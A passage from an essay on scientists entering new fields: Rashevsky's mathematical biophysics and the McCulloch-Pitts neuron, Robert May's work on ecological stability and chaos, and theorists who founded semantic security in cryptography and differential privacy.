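Rashevsky founded the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* in 1939, after the editor of the journal *Growth* told him that very few of its subscribers would appreciate his group's papers. Hoffmann (2013) considers the *Bulletin* instrumental in legitimizing the group's work. But Rashevsky was its editor and his own papers skipped the usual review, so he published without the criticism he needed. Weaver complained that Rashevsky wrote many very short papers full of references to his other very short papers. According to the Society for Mathematical Biology's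 *History of the Society*, Rashevsky's widow passed the journal to his former student Herbert Landahl, who founded the society and renamed the journal the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, which is still published.

Rashevsky was better at training people than at persuading biologists. Of the people he trained, Alston Householder became a leading figure in numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate solutions, and Robert Rosen, who took his doctorate in 1959, developed Rashevsky's "relational biology." Rashevsky had begun this work in 1954, after deciding that his physical models left out the organism as a whole. Relational biology studies how an organism's functions depend on one another, regardless of the materials that carry them out, and it was even further from what experimenters were doing than his earlier models.

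Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and experimental neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician of about twenty who had attended Rashevsky's seminar, published the best-known paper in the *Bulletin* in 1943. Abraham's earlier article *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002) traces its intellectual and institutional origins. McCulloch and Pitts left out the chemistry of nerves. In their model, a neuron either fires or does not at each time step. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired at the previous step and no inhibitory input did. A neuron with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs do, so it computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of one, it computes OR. An inhibitory input supplies NOT, so networks of these neurons can carry out any operation of propositional logic.

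Few biologists had a use for this model, since real neurons are much messier. But John von Neumann drew on it in 1945 to describe the design of an electronic computer, and it became an ancestor of the artificial neural networks in today's AI. Rashevsky's school partly trained Pitts and published the work, but the central idea, which replaced Rashevsky's differential equations with logic, did not come from the school. McCulloch later thanked Rashevsky for giving the world a place to publish the mathematics that biology needed.

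### The comparison with Delbrück

Delbrück learned to grow and count phages alongside Emory Ellis, while Rashevsky did only a little informal laboratory work in Pittsburgh. A theorist may not need to do experiments, though, because Luria did the ones in the fluctuation test. Delbrück's calculations were about the bacteria that Luria was counting. Rashevsky never formed a comparable partnership with Lillie, who was at the same university, worked with sea urchin eggs and had much the same picture of the cell.

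Phage researchers also shared a model system, the seven phages of Delbrück's treaty. Rashevsky instead worked with an ideal sphere, which other laboratories could not observe. He also moved on to other subjects, writing between 1939 and 1945 about cancer, the locomotion of snakes, the sizes of cities and the interaction of social classes. His student Alvin Weinberg thought Rashevsky covered so many subjects that he could hardly bring any of his models to a crucial test.

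Training explains less of the difference than one might expect, since Delbrück and Rashevsky both recruited outsiders and taught them seriously. Rashevsky's students Householder and Landahl even took courses in anatomy, physiology and neurology. But his students mostly learned to write papers for the *Bulletin*, while Delbrück's learned to do experiments that other phage workers could repeat. Rashevsky's move to the *Bulletin* was mostly a result of biologists' indifference, though it must have prolonged it. He had published twelve papers in life-science journals by 1933, and biologists invited him to Cold Spring Harbor in 1934, 1936 and 1940. They had seen his work and found it lacking before he had his own journal.

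The record best supports Abraham's explanation that biologists ignored Rashevsky's theories because they had so little connection to experiments. Osterhout, Grundfest, Linderstrøm-Lang and several reviewers of Rashevsky's books made this complaint or a similar one, in public and in private, and some of them wanted him to succeed. Hill's similar theory of nerves, which came with experiments, makes it unlikely that mathematics itself was the obstacle.

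We can only guess whether a good experimental partner would have saved the programme. Cell division depends on machinery that nobody in 1934 could see or isolate, and a partner might only have shown Rashevsky sooner that he was wrong. Delbrück was also wrong about the principle he hoped to find in biology, but his phage experiments were still useful. Rashevsky's calculations about cell division were of little use to biologists unless the forces he assumed were real.

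## Robert May's move from physics to ecology

Robert May (1936–2020) was a professor of theoretical physics at the University of Sydney when he took up ecology. He became known for two results. In 1972 he showed that a large community of species interacting at random becomes less stable as it gains species and links between them, although most ecologists at the time believed that complexity made communities more stable. In 1976 he explained to a wide scientific audience how a one-line equation for population size can produce fluctuations that look random. He later became the British government's chief scientific adviser and president of the Royal Society.

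### From superconductors to food webs

May was already a senior researcher. After a doctorate on superconductivity, he turned down posts at Harvard, Chicago and Duke to go home to Sydney. In 1969, at 33, he received one of the University of Sydney's first two personal professorships, according to the Australian Academy of Science's 2008 interview, *Lord Robert May, physicist and ecologist*. Neither Delbrück nor Rashevsky had comparable standing when he left physics. But Krebs, Hassell and Godfray (2022), in *Lord Robert May of Oxford 1936–2020*, quote May as saying that as a physicist he was "doing ok but not particularly outstandingly". Gabriel Popkin, who profiled him for the American Physical Society, writes that May saw himself as a pencil-and-paper theorist in a field that increasingly relied on computers.

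May's move began when he joined a group promoting social responsibility in science and realised he did not know what he was supposed to be responsible about. He read Kenneth Watt's textbook on ecology and resource management. Watt set out the principle that ecosystems with more species and more interactions are more stable, and remarked that this was contrary to common experience. May extended the standard equations for one predator and one prey to many of each, and found that the larger system was less stable.

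He took this to Charles Birch, the head of biology at Sydney and co-author of a leading ecology textbook. Birch thought mathematics was of little use in ecology, but he invited May to give a seminar and told him to send the result to Watt, who called it a milestone. Birch also put him in touch with ecologists who were friendlier to mathematics: John Maynard Smith at Sussex, Richard Southwood at Imperial College London and Robert MacArthur at Princeton.

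May had already arranged a sabbatical for 1970–71 to work on plasma physics in England and astrophysics in Princeton, but he spent much of it on ecology. At Southwood's field station he met the insect ecologist Michael Hassell. In Princeton he visited MacArthur, the leading theoretical ecologist in the United States. MacArthur had asked a colleague to call him to the telephone after ten minutes in case May was wasting his time, but he came back and talked for another hour and a half. MacArthur, who was dying of cancer, asked whether May would like to succeed him.

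May declined, returned to Sydney and wrote a book on stability and complexity in about six months. His wife Judith then persuaded him to ring Princeton and ask whether the job was still open. He moved there in 1973 without asking about the salary. The ecologists who helped him had little reason to welcome his result, since Birch distrusted the method and MacArthur had published one of the best-known arguments for the belief May was attacking.

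### Deriving the stability criterion

The belief that "complexity begets stability" goes back at least to 1880, as Dunne notes in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. MacArthur argued in 1955 that a community in which energy can flow along many routes should survive the loss of one route. The English ecologist Charles Elton added that mathematical models of one predator and one prey are usually unstable. May thought this argument was incomplete, because nobody had shown that models with many species were any more stable.

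In 1970 Gardner and Ashby simulated systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables connected at random, and found that they suddenly became unstable when they had too many connections. May worked out where this threshold lies for systems with many variables.

Suppose that *S* species live together in equilibrium and something slightly disturbs their numbers. Let *u<sub>i</sub>* be the distance of species *i* from its equilibrium. For small disturbances,

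d*u<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*u<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>j</sub>*.

The first term is self-damping, which returns a species on its own towards equilibrium. May chose the unit of time so that the damping has strength 1. The number *b<sub>ij</sub>* is the effect of species *j* on species *i*. He assumed that a fraction *C* of these effects, called the connectance, are nonzero, and drew the nonzero ones at random from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.

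If a typical disturbance has size *u*, the push on any one species is a sum of about *SC* terms of size *σu*. About half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. As in a random walk, the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms, so it is *σ*√(*SC*) *u*. Damping pulls the species back with strength *u*, so the effect of the interactions exceeds the damping when *σ*√(*SC*) is greater than 1.

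This explains the square root but falls short of a proof, because a disturbance keeps growing only if the pushes reinforce the pattern that caused them. The patterns that reproduce themselves in this way are the eigenvectors of the matrix of effects, and the corresponding eigenvalues give their growth rates. For large *S* the eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane, centred on zero, with radius *σ*√(*SC*). Damping subtracts 1 from each of them and so moves the centre of the disc to −1. Every disturbance dies away if the whole disc lies to the left of zero, which requires

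*σ*√(*SC*) < 1.

A large random community is almost certainly stable below this threshold and almost certainly unstable above it.

With *σ* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1, each species responds to about a tenth of the others. For 30 species, *σ*√(*SC*) is 0.5 × √3, or 0.87, so the community should be stable. But its most persistent disturbance shrinks at a rate of only about 0.13, so it takes seven or eight times as long to fade as a disturbance of a species living alone. For 60 species, *σ*√(*SC*) is 0.5 × √6, or 1.22, and some disturbances grow. The threshold is 40 species. To keep 60 species stable, the connectance would have to fall below 6.7% or *σ* below 0.41.

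May adapted his argument from the physicist Eugene Wigner's work on the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. Krebs and colleagues describe the derivation as part formal mathematics and part heuristic insight. The result agreed with Gardner and Ashby's simulations to within 30%, even for four variables. Ecologists now cite papers by Girko in 1985 and Tao and colleagues in 2010 for the mathematics of the disc.

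### Objections from ecologists, and replies

May acknowledged that real food webs are not random, and told his interviewer that ecosystems are "the winnowed product of evolution". *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes his model as a counterexample, which is the fairest reading. The model shows that complexity does not produce stability by itself, but it doesn't show that complex natural communities are unstable. Many of them plainly persist, so May concluded that they must have some special structure that ecologists should look for. His 1972 paper suggested that species might be arranged in blocks. By Gardner and Ashby's figures, a random community of 12 species with a connectance of 15% is essentially never stable. If the same number of links join species only within three separate groups of four, the chance of stability is 35%.

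Testing the criterion on real communities was harder. If interactions are equally strong in small and large webs, connectance should fall in inverse proportion to the number of species. Ecologists debated this prediction in a series of papers in Nature between 1978 and 1980, including Yodzis's *The connectance of real ecosystems* (1980). But connectance alone can't show whether a community meets the criterion, because a large, densely linked web meets it if its links are weak enough. Ecologists had seldom measured the strength of the links. Measuring it requires estimating how each species responds to a small change in each of the others, which takes a great deal of fieldwork even for a modest pond.

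The criterion also assumes that the community has an equilibrium, and it cannot show whether an unstable community would lose one species or most of them. "Stability" can mean different things. In grassland experiments, David Tilman and his students found that more diverse plots were more resilient to environmental change. This supports the old belief in one sense of the word, but May calculated whether a community returns to equilibrium after a very small disturbance.

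The most important reply came forty years later. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept May's method but specified how species interact. In a random matrix, the effect of a hare on a lynx has nothing to do with the effect of the lynx on the hare. In nature the two have opposite signs, which creates a brake: more hares mean more lynxes, and more lynxes mean fewer hares. When both effects have the same sign, as when two species compete or help each other, the pair amplifies a disturbance. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two effects, the criterion becomes

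*σ*√(*SC*)(1 + *ρ*) < 1.

For predators and prey whose interaction strengths follow a normal distribution, *ρ* is −2/π, or about −0.64. For an equal mixture of competition and mutual help, it is about +0.64. With *σ* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1 as before, the two cases give widely different results.

| How species interact | Smallest community that breaks the criterion |
|---|---|
| Competition and mutual help, mixed equally | 15 species |
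| At random, as in May's model | 41 species |
| As predators and prey | 303 species |

Allesina and Tang also found that some structures ecologists had expected to stabilise food webs made them less stable, so their work only partly supports May's critics. In simulations with the same settings, predator–prey webs with no further structure had at least an even chance of being stable with up to 314 species. When they arranged the links by the niche model, a standard recipe for realistic food webs, the limit fell to 149. Adding many weak links while keeping *σ* the same also made predator–prey webs less stable.

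Field data don't support a simple rule in either direction. Ecologists calculated the stability of 116 measured food webs and found no association with the number of species, the connectance or the strength of interactions. A correlation between the effects of predators on prey and of prey on predators, combined with many weak interactions, kept these webs stable. Allesina and Tang had suggested that structure and weak links might together stabilise a web even if each destabilises it alone.

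Work on the criterion continues. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, drops the random matrices and gives a condition that researchers can check for any particular community. Thorne splits each interaction into an exchange and an imbalance. If a prey species affects its predator by +0.9 and the predator affects it by −1.1, the exchange is 1.0 and the imbalance is −0.1. The exchanges cancel out however large they are, so a community is stable if its imbalances, taken together, are weaker than its weakest self-damping. Some communities that fail this condition are stable too. *Heterogeneity among and competition between life stages together extend the stability boundary* (2026) relaxes another of May's assumptions, that all members of a species are alike.

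### Chaos in a one-line equation

Many insects live for one season and die before their young emerge, so ecologists can count them generation by generation. May's review *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics* (1976) takes as its main example the logistic map,

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *ax*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *x* is the population as a fraction of the size at which crowding would wipe out the next generation, and *a* is the factor by which a very small population multiplies. When *a* is greater than 1, a population of 1 − 1/*a* stays constant. Each generation multiplies a small deviation from that size by 2 − *a*. At *a* = 2.8 this multiplier is −0.8, so the population overshoots by less each time and settles at that size. At *a* = 3.2 it is −1.2, so the deviations grow until crowding limits them and the population alternates between a high value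 and a low one.

| *a* | Eight successive generations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.32, 0.44, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Steady |
| 3.2 | 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80 | Cycle of two |
| 3.5 (after settling) | 0.38, 0.83, 0.50, 0.87, 0.38, 0.83, 0.50, 0.87 | Cycle of four |
| 3.9 | 0.62, 0.92, 0.30, 0.82, 0.57, 0.96, 0.16, 0.51 | Chaos |

All these populations start at 0.20. As *a* rises past 3, the cycle keeps doubling in length, after smaller and smaller increases in *a*, until about 3.57. Above that value the population becomes chaotic, and its numbers may never repeat even though the equation contains no chance. Regular cycles return in some narrow ranges of *a*. Small differences also grow. If the population in the last row starts at 0.201 instead of 0.200, it stays within 0.03 of the original for six generations, but by the eleventh the two are at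 0.72 and 0.34.

May found the doubling himself but could not work out what came after it, and he wrote the question on the blackboard outside his office in Princeton. When he raised it in a seminar at the University of Maryland, the mathematician James Yorke replied that he knew what came next but had not known about the doubling. Yorke and a student, Tien-Yien Li, had already introduced the word "chaos" for this behavior. A referee for Nature thought May's review was too mathematical to interest anyone, but the journal published it because an editor asked Maynard Smith for a second opinion.

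Ecologists had been arguing for decades over why populations fluctuate. Some, including Birch, stressed weather and other outside events, while others stressed crowding, which people expected to keep a population steady in the absence of outside disturbances. May showed that crowding alone could produce counts as erratic as any caused by the weather, so an irregular record was no longer evidence of an irregular environment or careless counting. If a population is chaotic, no one can predict its distant future, even with a perfect model, but May and his former student George Sugihara later showed that forecasts a few steps ahead are still possible.

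It was less clear that wild populations behave this way. The review includes estimates from fitting a related equation to 24 field populations, and most were in the range that leads to a steady state. Four laboratory populations tended towards cycles or chaos. May warned that squeezing a population's whole environment into one or two constants "may do great violence to the reality". Later studies fitted similar equations to more data and found little chaos, and by the mid-1990s the idea had fallen out of fashion, according to Quanta Magazine (2022).

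Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch reopened the question in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022). They analysed 172 population records with methods that do not assume a particular equation and can allow for the influence of other species. Their most cautious method classified 34% of the records as chaotic, most often those of plankton and least often those of mammals. When they restricted it to models like May's, in which next year's population depends only on this year's, the share fell to 9.9%. Many records came from the same few places, and if each place counts only once, 12 of 57 were chaotic. Even so, ecologists seem to have missed much of the chaos by using simple equations like the one that introduced them to it.

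### Problems, rigor and taste

May's largest effect was on which problems ecologists studied. Before 1972 they took it for granted that complexity stabilises communities, and afterwards they had to find out which kinds of complexity do. Work on food webs over the next fifty years was mostly an attempt to answer that question. May was not far ahead of others, however. Watt had already doubted the old principle in print, and Gardner and Ashby had found the sudden loss of stability in small systems. May acknowledged that several people had independently discovered the main features of the logistic map, and that at least six groups had worked out the order in which its cycles appear. Somebody else would probably have brought both results to ecology within a few years. May saw sooner than others what the results meant for ecologists, and he had the contacts to make ecologists listen.

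May started working with field researchers much earlier than most theorists would have. *Stability in Insect Host-Parasite Models* (Hassell and May, 1973) lists his address as the Department of Theoretical Physics in Sydney.

His effect on rigor was more mixed. Defenders of the old belief now had to define "complex" and "stable" instead of relying on intuition about buffers and alternative routes. But his derivation was not a full proof, and for decades ecologists had few measurements to compare with the criterion. He had more data to draw on in his work on infectious diseases with the ecologist Roy Anderson, because records of human illness are plentiful. Anthony Ives, an ecologist and former student of May's, told Popkin that the field had become much more quantitative and that May was largely responsible.

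May liked very simple models of complicated things. He compared himself to a weed that colonises empty ground, and said he liked to "get in early when you can do nice, simple things". This approach worked well for HIV. He and a colleague modelled its spread in Africa using a few key factors, such as infection rates between sexual partners, and predicted a faster epidemic than the World Health Organization's far more detailed model did. By May's account, the simple model was right. The approach worked less well when he and MacArthur derived a limit on how similar two species can be and still live side by side. May hoped the limit would hold generally, but other ecologists, often using his own methods, found that it depends heavily on the biology of the species.

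If May's own estimate of his work in physics was fair, the field probably lost little when he left. At a birthday gathering late in his career, he told colleagues and former students that nobody could enter ecology the way he had any more, by starting a few collaborations and immediately seeing how to advance the field.

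## Theoretical computer scientists in cryptography and data privacy

The theoretical computer scientists who went into cryptography around 1980, and into data privacy some twenty years later, mostly brought definitions, whereas the physicists who entered biology and ecology mostly brought models. People in cryptography wanted "secure" systems and people in data privacy wanted "private" ones, but they could not say exactly when a practical system met that aim. The newcomers wrote down conditions that a system either meets or fails, and then proved that some systems meet them.

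### Encryption that nobody had broken yet

For centuries people judged a cipher by whether anyone had broken it. Claude Shannon offered a better standard in 1949 with *perfect secrecy*, which means an eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message. But it requires a secret key as long as the message, and each key can be used only once.

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a more practical arrangement, *public-key encryption*, in which each user publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps secret the information needed to decrypt them. In the best-known version, RSA, the user multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n* and publishes *n* with an exponent *s*. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power *s*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. Nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to reverse this without knowing the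 primes.

Michael Rabin studied the case *s* = 2 and proved that anyone who could reverse the squaring for even a small share of numbers could also factor *n*. Someone trying to factor *n* squares a random number and gives the result to the codebreaker. A square has four square roots in this arithmetic, so half the time the codebreaker returns one that is neither the original number nor its negative, and that root and the original number together reveal a factor.

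Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali were graduate students at Berkeley when they noticed that Rabin's theorem doesn't rule out a codebreaker who can read everyone's messages. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) points out that real messages are a tiny share of all numbers. A codebreaker who could recover only English sentences would fail on the square of a random number, and so would be no help in factoring.

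They were also working on how to play poker by telephone, using encrypted numbers as cards. Richard Lipton had shown that an existing scheme leaked one bit about the hidden cards, which could ruin a game even if nobody could decrypt a whole card. A function can be hard to reverse and still leak a bit. For example, the powers of 2 from 2<sup>1</sup> to 2<sup>10</sup> leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1 when divided by 11. With a suitable large prime in place of 11, finding the exponent from the remainder is very hard. But the exponent is even exactly when the remainder is a square in this arithmetic, which is quick to test, so anyone can find the exponent's last binary digit.

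### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, required that an adversary who knows the encryption method and sees the encrypted message learn nothing about its contents. The 1984 paper defines this requirement precisely by comparing games. In one game, the adversary knows how likely each message is and guesses a fact about the message without seeing anything. In another, the adversary chooses which fact to guess and sees the encrypted message before guessing. A system has *semantic security* if no adversary with realistic computing power guesses noticeably better with the encrypted message than without it.

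Suppose a general sends "wait" 70% of the time and "attack" 30% of the time. An adversary who always guesses "wait" is right 70% of the time. If seeing the encrypted message lets the adversary guess right 71% of the time, no matter how long the key is, the system is not semantically secure.

Checking every possible fact about every possible message would be hard, so Goldwasser and Micali also defined a simpler test. The adversary names two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to say which it is. They proved that a system is semantically secure if no realistic adversary can do better than chance on this test.

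RSA in its basic form fails the test. If *n* = 33 and *s* = 3, and the number 2 means "sell" and 5 means "buy", then "sell" is encrypted as 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, and "buy" as 26, the remainder when 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 is divided by 33. An eavesdropper who sees 26 can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. This attack requires no factoring, and it always works, with keys of any length, against every public-key system that encrypts the same message in the same way each time. A secure system therefore has to use chance, so that each message has many possible encryptions.

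Goldwasser and Micali built an encryption system that encodes a message one bit at a time. In a toy version, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 7 and publishes their product, 21, together with the number 5. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 21 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 21. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 5 before dividing. A 0 comes out as 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 as 5, 17 or 20. To decrypt, the receiver divides this number by the secret factor 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1. With very large primes, telling which numbers stand for 0 and which for 1 without knowing the factors appears to be extremely hard. The system is wasteful, because each bit becomes a number as long as the published product. At 2,048 bits per number, a page of 3,000 characters would take about six megabytes.

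### Proof by reduction

Goldwasser and Micali used a *reduction* to prove that no adversary can win. A reduction turns any successful attack into a solution to a problem that mathematicians believe is hard.

1. *Assume an attack.* An eavesdropper has a program that outputs "yes" for 80% of the encryptions of 000 but for only 20% of the encryptions of 111.

2. *Change one bit at a time.* Going from 000 to 100, 110 and 111, the share of "yes" falls by 60 points in three steps. At least one step must account for 20 points or more. Say it is the step from 100 to 110.

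3. *Insert the unknown number.* Those two messages differ only in the middle bit. To find out whether some number encodes 0 or 1, put it in the middle, encrypt the outer bits normally and run the program. Guessing 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no" is right at least 60% of the time on average.

4. *Repeat.* Multiplying the unknown number by random squares gives fresh encryptions of the same bit, so running the program many times settles the answer.

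The eavesdropper's program would therefore solve the number problem the system relies on. If that problem is as hard as it seems, no such program exists.

The proof is conditional. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that complexity theory could not yet show that even the standard hard problems require more than a modest amount of computation. A reduction lets people worry about a few old problems in number theory, which many more people have tried to solve, instead of about each new system separately.

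*The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) showed that three very different definitions of security, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao, are essentially equivalent. When people arrive at the same condition from different intuitions, the definition is less likely to have been chosen just to make someone's proof work. But Yao's work suggests that cryptography would have had an exact definition within a few years even without Goldwasser and Micali. They were also not senior researchers, so their case is evidence for the value of training in complexity theory but little evidence about the value of eminence.

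### The dispute over "provable security"

By the 2000s a proof of this kind had become a common selling point for new cryptographic systems. Neal Koblitz, a number theorist who had moved into cryptography and co-invented one of its main methods, thought people claimed too much for these proofs. *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007) argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics "is often of limited relevance here" and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers.

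One of their complaints is that definitions leave out real attacks. Goldwasser and Micali's adversary is a "passive line-tapper", who listens but never sends anything or touches the machine. Real attackers have recovered secret keys through *side channels*, such as how long a chip takes to decrypt or how much power it draws. Others have attacked the encryption of web traffic by sending altered messages and observing the server's error responses about the padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes's retrospective on fifteen years of such critiques, lists both kinds of attack under "Inadequate Definitions".

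Critics also complain that a reduction can be too loose to mean much in practice. The 1984 proof turns an eavesdropper with an advantage of *ε* on messages of *l* bits into a method that classifies a single number correctly with probability at least 1/2 + *ε*/(5*l*). If the advantage is 1% and the message has a million bits, the method is guaranteed to be right only 50.0000002% of the time. Distinguishing that from guessing takes around 10<sup>17</sup> runs. If that many runs would take longer than factoring *n*, the theorem does not rule out a practical attack on keys of that size.

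The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich replied in his essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that the critics had misunderstood the theory. The usual defence is that a proof covers only the attacker described in the definition, and that readers should know this. When somebody finds an attack outside the definition, cryptographers can write a stronger definition. They did this for attackers who send altered messages. For example, they required that nobody can turn an encrypted bid into an encryption of a slightly higher bid. Side channels are harder to cover because they depend on the device as well as the mathematics.

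Koblitz and Menezes were right that buyers of a "provably secure" product could easily misread the label. But their examples don't show that cryptographers would do better without definitions. The same gaps existed before 1982, when nobody had a list of assumptions to search for them. The comma-free genetic code was also flawless mathematics about the wrong model. It took an experiment in another field to expose that error, whereas cryptography has attackers who look for such gaps for a living.

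### From encryption to privacy

Cynthia Dwork helped strengthen the definitions of secure encryption. According to Harvard's short biography, *Cynthia Dwork*, some of her earliest work laid foundations for distributed systems, in which many computers must cooperate even when some fail. She was well established at Microsoft when she took up privacy in the early 2000s, so she was a senior researcher in a way that Goldwasser and Micali were not. She moved less far from her original field than Robert May did, since she remained a theoretical computer scientist, but most of the people already working on privacy were statisticians.

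Dwork told the journalist Julia Angwin that her work on privacy began with conversations with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum about what privacy could mean in streets full of cameras. Dwork wanted to work on a part of that question where mathematics could help, and she chose the problem of publishing statistics about a population without exposing anyone in it.

The common practice was to remove names and other obvious identifiers. In the 1990s Massachusetts released medical records of state employees that still contained each patient's date of birth, sex and postal code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched them to the public list of voters and found the governor's records. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives this as an example of a linkage attack, which combines released data with information from elsewhere. Nobody can list in advance everything an attacker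 might know, so removing a fixed set of columns can't guarantee privacy.

Publishing only totals doesn't solve the problem. If a hospital reports how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and how many patients other than X have it, subtraction reveals X's status. Making the totals slightly wrong doesn't protect patients enough either. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that if an attacker asks how many people in each possible group have a "yes", and every answer is within *E* of the truth, the attacker can reconstruct a database of yes-or-no entries with at most 4*E* mistakes. The attacker discards every candidate database whose total for any group differs from the answer by more than *E*. The true database is never discarded. Any other remaining database can be wrong about at most 2*E* of the people whose true entry is "no", because its total for that group and the true total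 are both within *E* of the same answer. The same holds for the people whose true entry is "yes". With 1,000 people and answers off by at most 2, the attacker gets at least 992 people right.

Dinur and Nissim thought this was the end of private data analysis. Dwork was thinking about Hotmail, which had about 500 million users, and realised that nobody could ask 500 million questions without being noticed and cut off. She suggested to Nissim that they limit the number of questions, a small change to the problem and a good example of research taste.

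They still needed a definition of privacy. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. This is very close to semantic security, but it is unattainable for useful statistics. Dwork's example is an attacker who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Turing's height to the attacker, even though he isn't in it. Encryption can hide a message from an eavesdropper while letting the intended reader read it, but anyone who reads published statistics may also be the attacker.

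### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), therefore compared two databases that differ in one person's data. A method *K* of answering questions by partly random means has *ε*-*differential privacy* if, for every such pair *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

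One person's entry does not make any answer much more or less likely. An insurer may still learn from a study that smoking causes cancer, and may charge smokers more, but that would happen whether or not any particular smoker took part.

Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, satisfies the definition. To ask whether people have ever cheated on their taxes, have each person flip a fair coin in secret. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheater says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for "no", so *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> = 3 and

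*ε* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The researcher can still estimate what share of people cheat. If that share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. When 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate of *p* is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%. The coins make this estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered truthfully without coins.

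The table shows the most that an answer can raise an observer's suspicion that a person cheated. The observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of this, and may know everyone else's data.

| *ε* | Largest ratio, *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% |
| ln 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

Under the definition, a designer can call almost anything differentially private by choosing a large enough *ε*. According to course slides from the University of Washington, real products have used values of 2, 4 and 8 for each feature, and the values for separate releases add up.

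The 2006 paper also explains how much noise to add to a statistic. The analyst first finds the statistic's *sensitivity*, the most that one person's data can change it, and then adds random noise with a typical size of the sensitivity divided by *ε*. A simple count has a sensitivity of 1, so at *ε* = 0.1 the answer is typically off by about 10. An error of that size is negligible in a count of a million people but makes a count of twelve useless.

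Cryptographers normally want leakage to be small enough to ignore. Dwork and her co-authors showed that useful statistics about a database can't meet this standard. Changing everyone in a database of *n* people, one at a time, changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*nε*</sup>. If *ε* is far smaller than 1/*n*, completely different populations give nearly the same answers, and the statistics are worthless. So the researchers gave up part of cryptography's standard and wrote that *ε* is "a parameter chosen by policy". Rashevsky never adjusted to biologists' demands in a comparable way.

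Others were close here too. The paper acknowledges that Evfimievski and colleagues had already used the same condition for a limited class of methods.

### The 2020 census

Apple, Google and Microsoft have all used differential privacy to collect data from people's devices. Its hardest test was at the US Census Bureau, which must by law keep individual answers confidential. States use the bureau's counts to draw voting districts. In 2016 the bureau attacked its own published tables. Angwin reports that the bureau reconstructed the location, sex, age and ethnicity of 46% of the population, and re-identified more than 52 million people, about one resident in six, by linking the results to commercial data.

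Since 1990 the Census Bureau had protected census records mainly by swapping some of them between places. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy, with a total *ε* of about 17 for the redistricting data on people. That is a very weak worst-case guarantee, although an actual attacker may be much less successful than the worst case allows.

Many states and civil rights groups objected that the noise had damaged the data, especially for minorities. Some damage to small groups is unavoidable, because a method that hides one person's contribution also makes a count of twelve less accurate. But Dwork blamed most of the error on a step that privacy doesn't require. Random noise can turn a count negative, and the bureau forced every count to be zero or more. Suppose an empty block gets noise of +2 or −2 with equal probability. The noisy counts average zero, but if the bureau replaces −2 with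 0, they average 1. Across thousands of nearly empty blocks, this adds residents who don't exist. The arithmetic is right, though Dwork is one of the method's inventors and hardly neutral. She wanted the bureau to drop this step or publish the noisy counts as well.

On 4 June 2026 the US government banned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. They must instead use coarsening, such as rounding or merging categories, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. The ban covers swapping but doesn't affect data already published. The Census Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030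 census in mid-2027.

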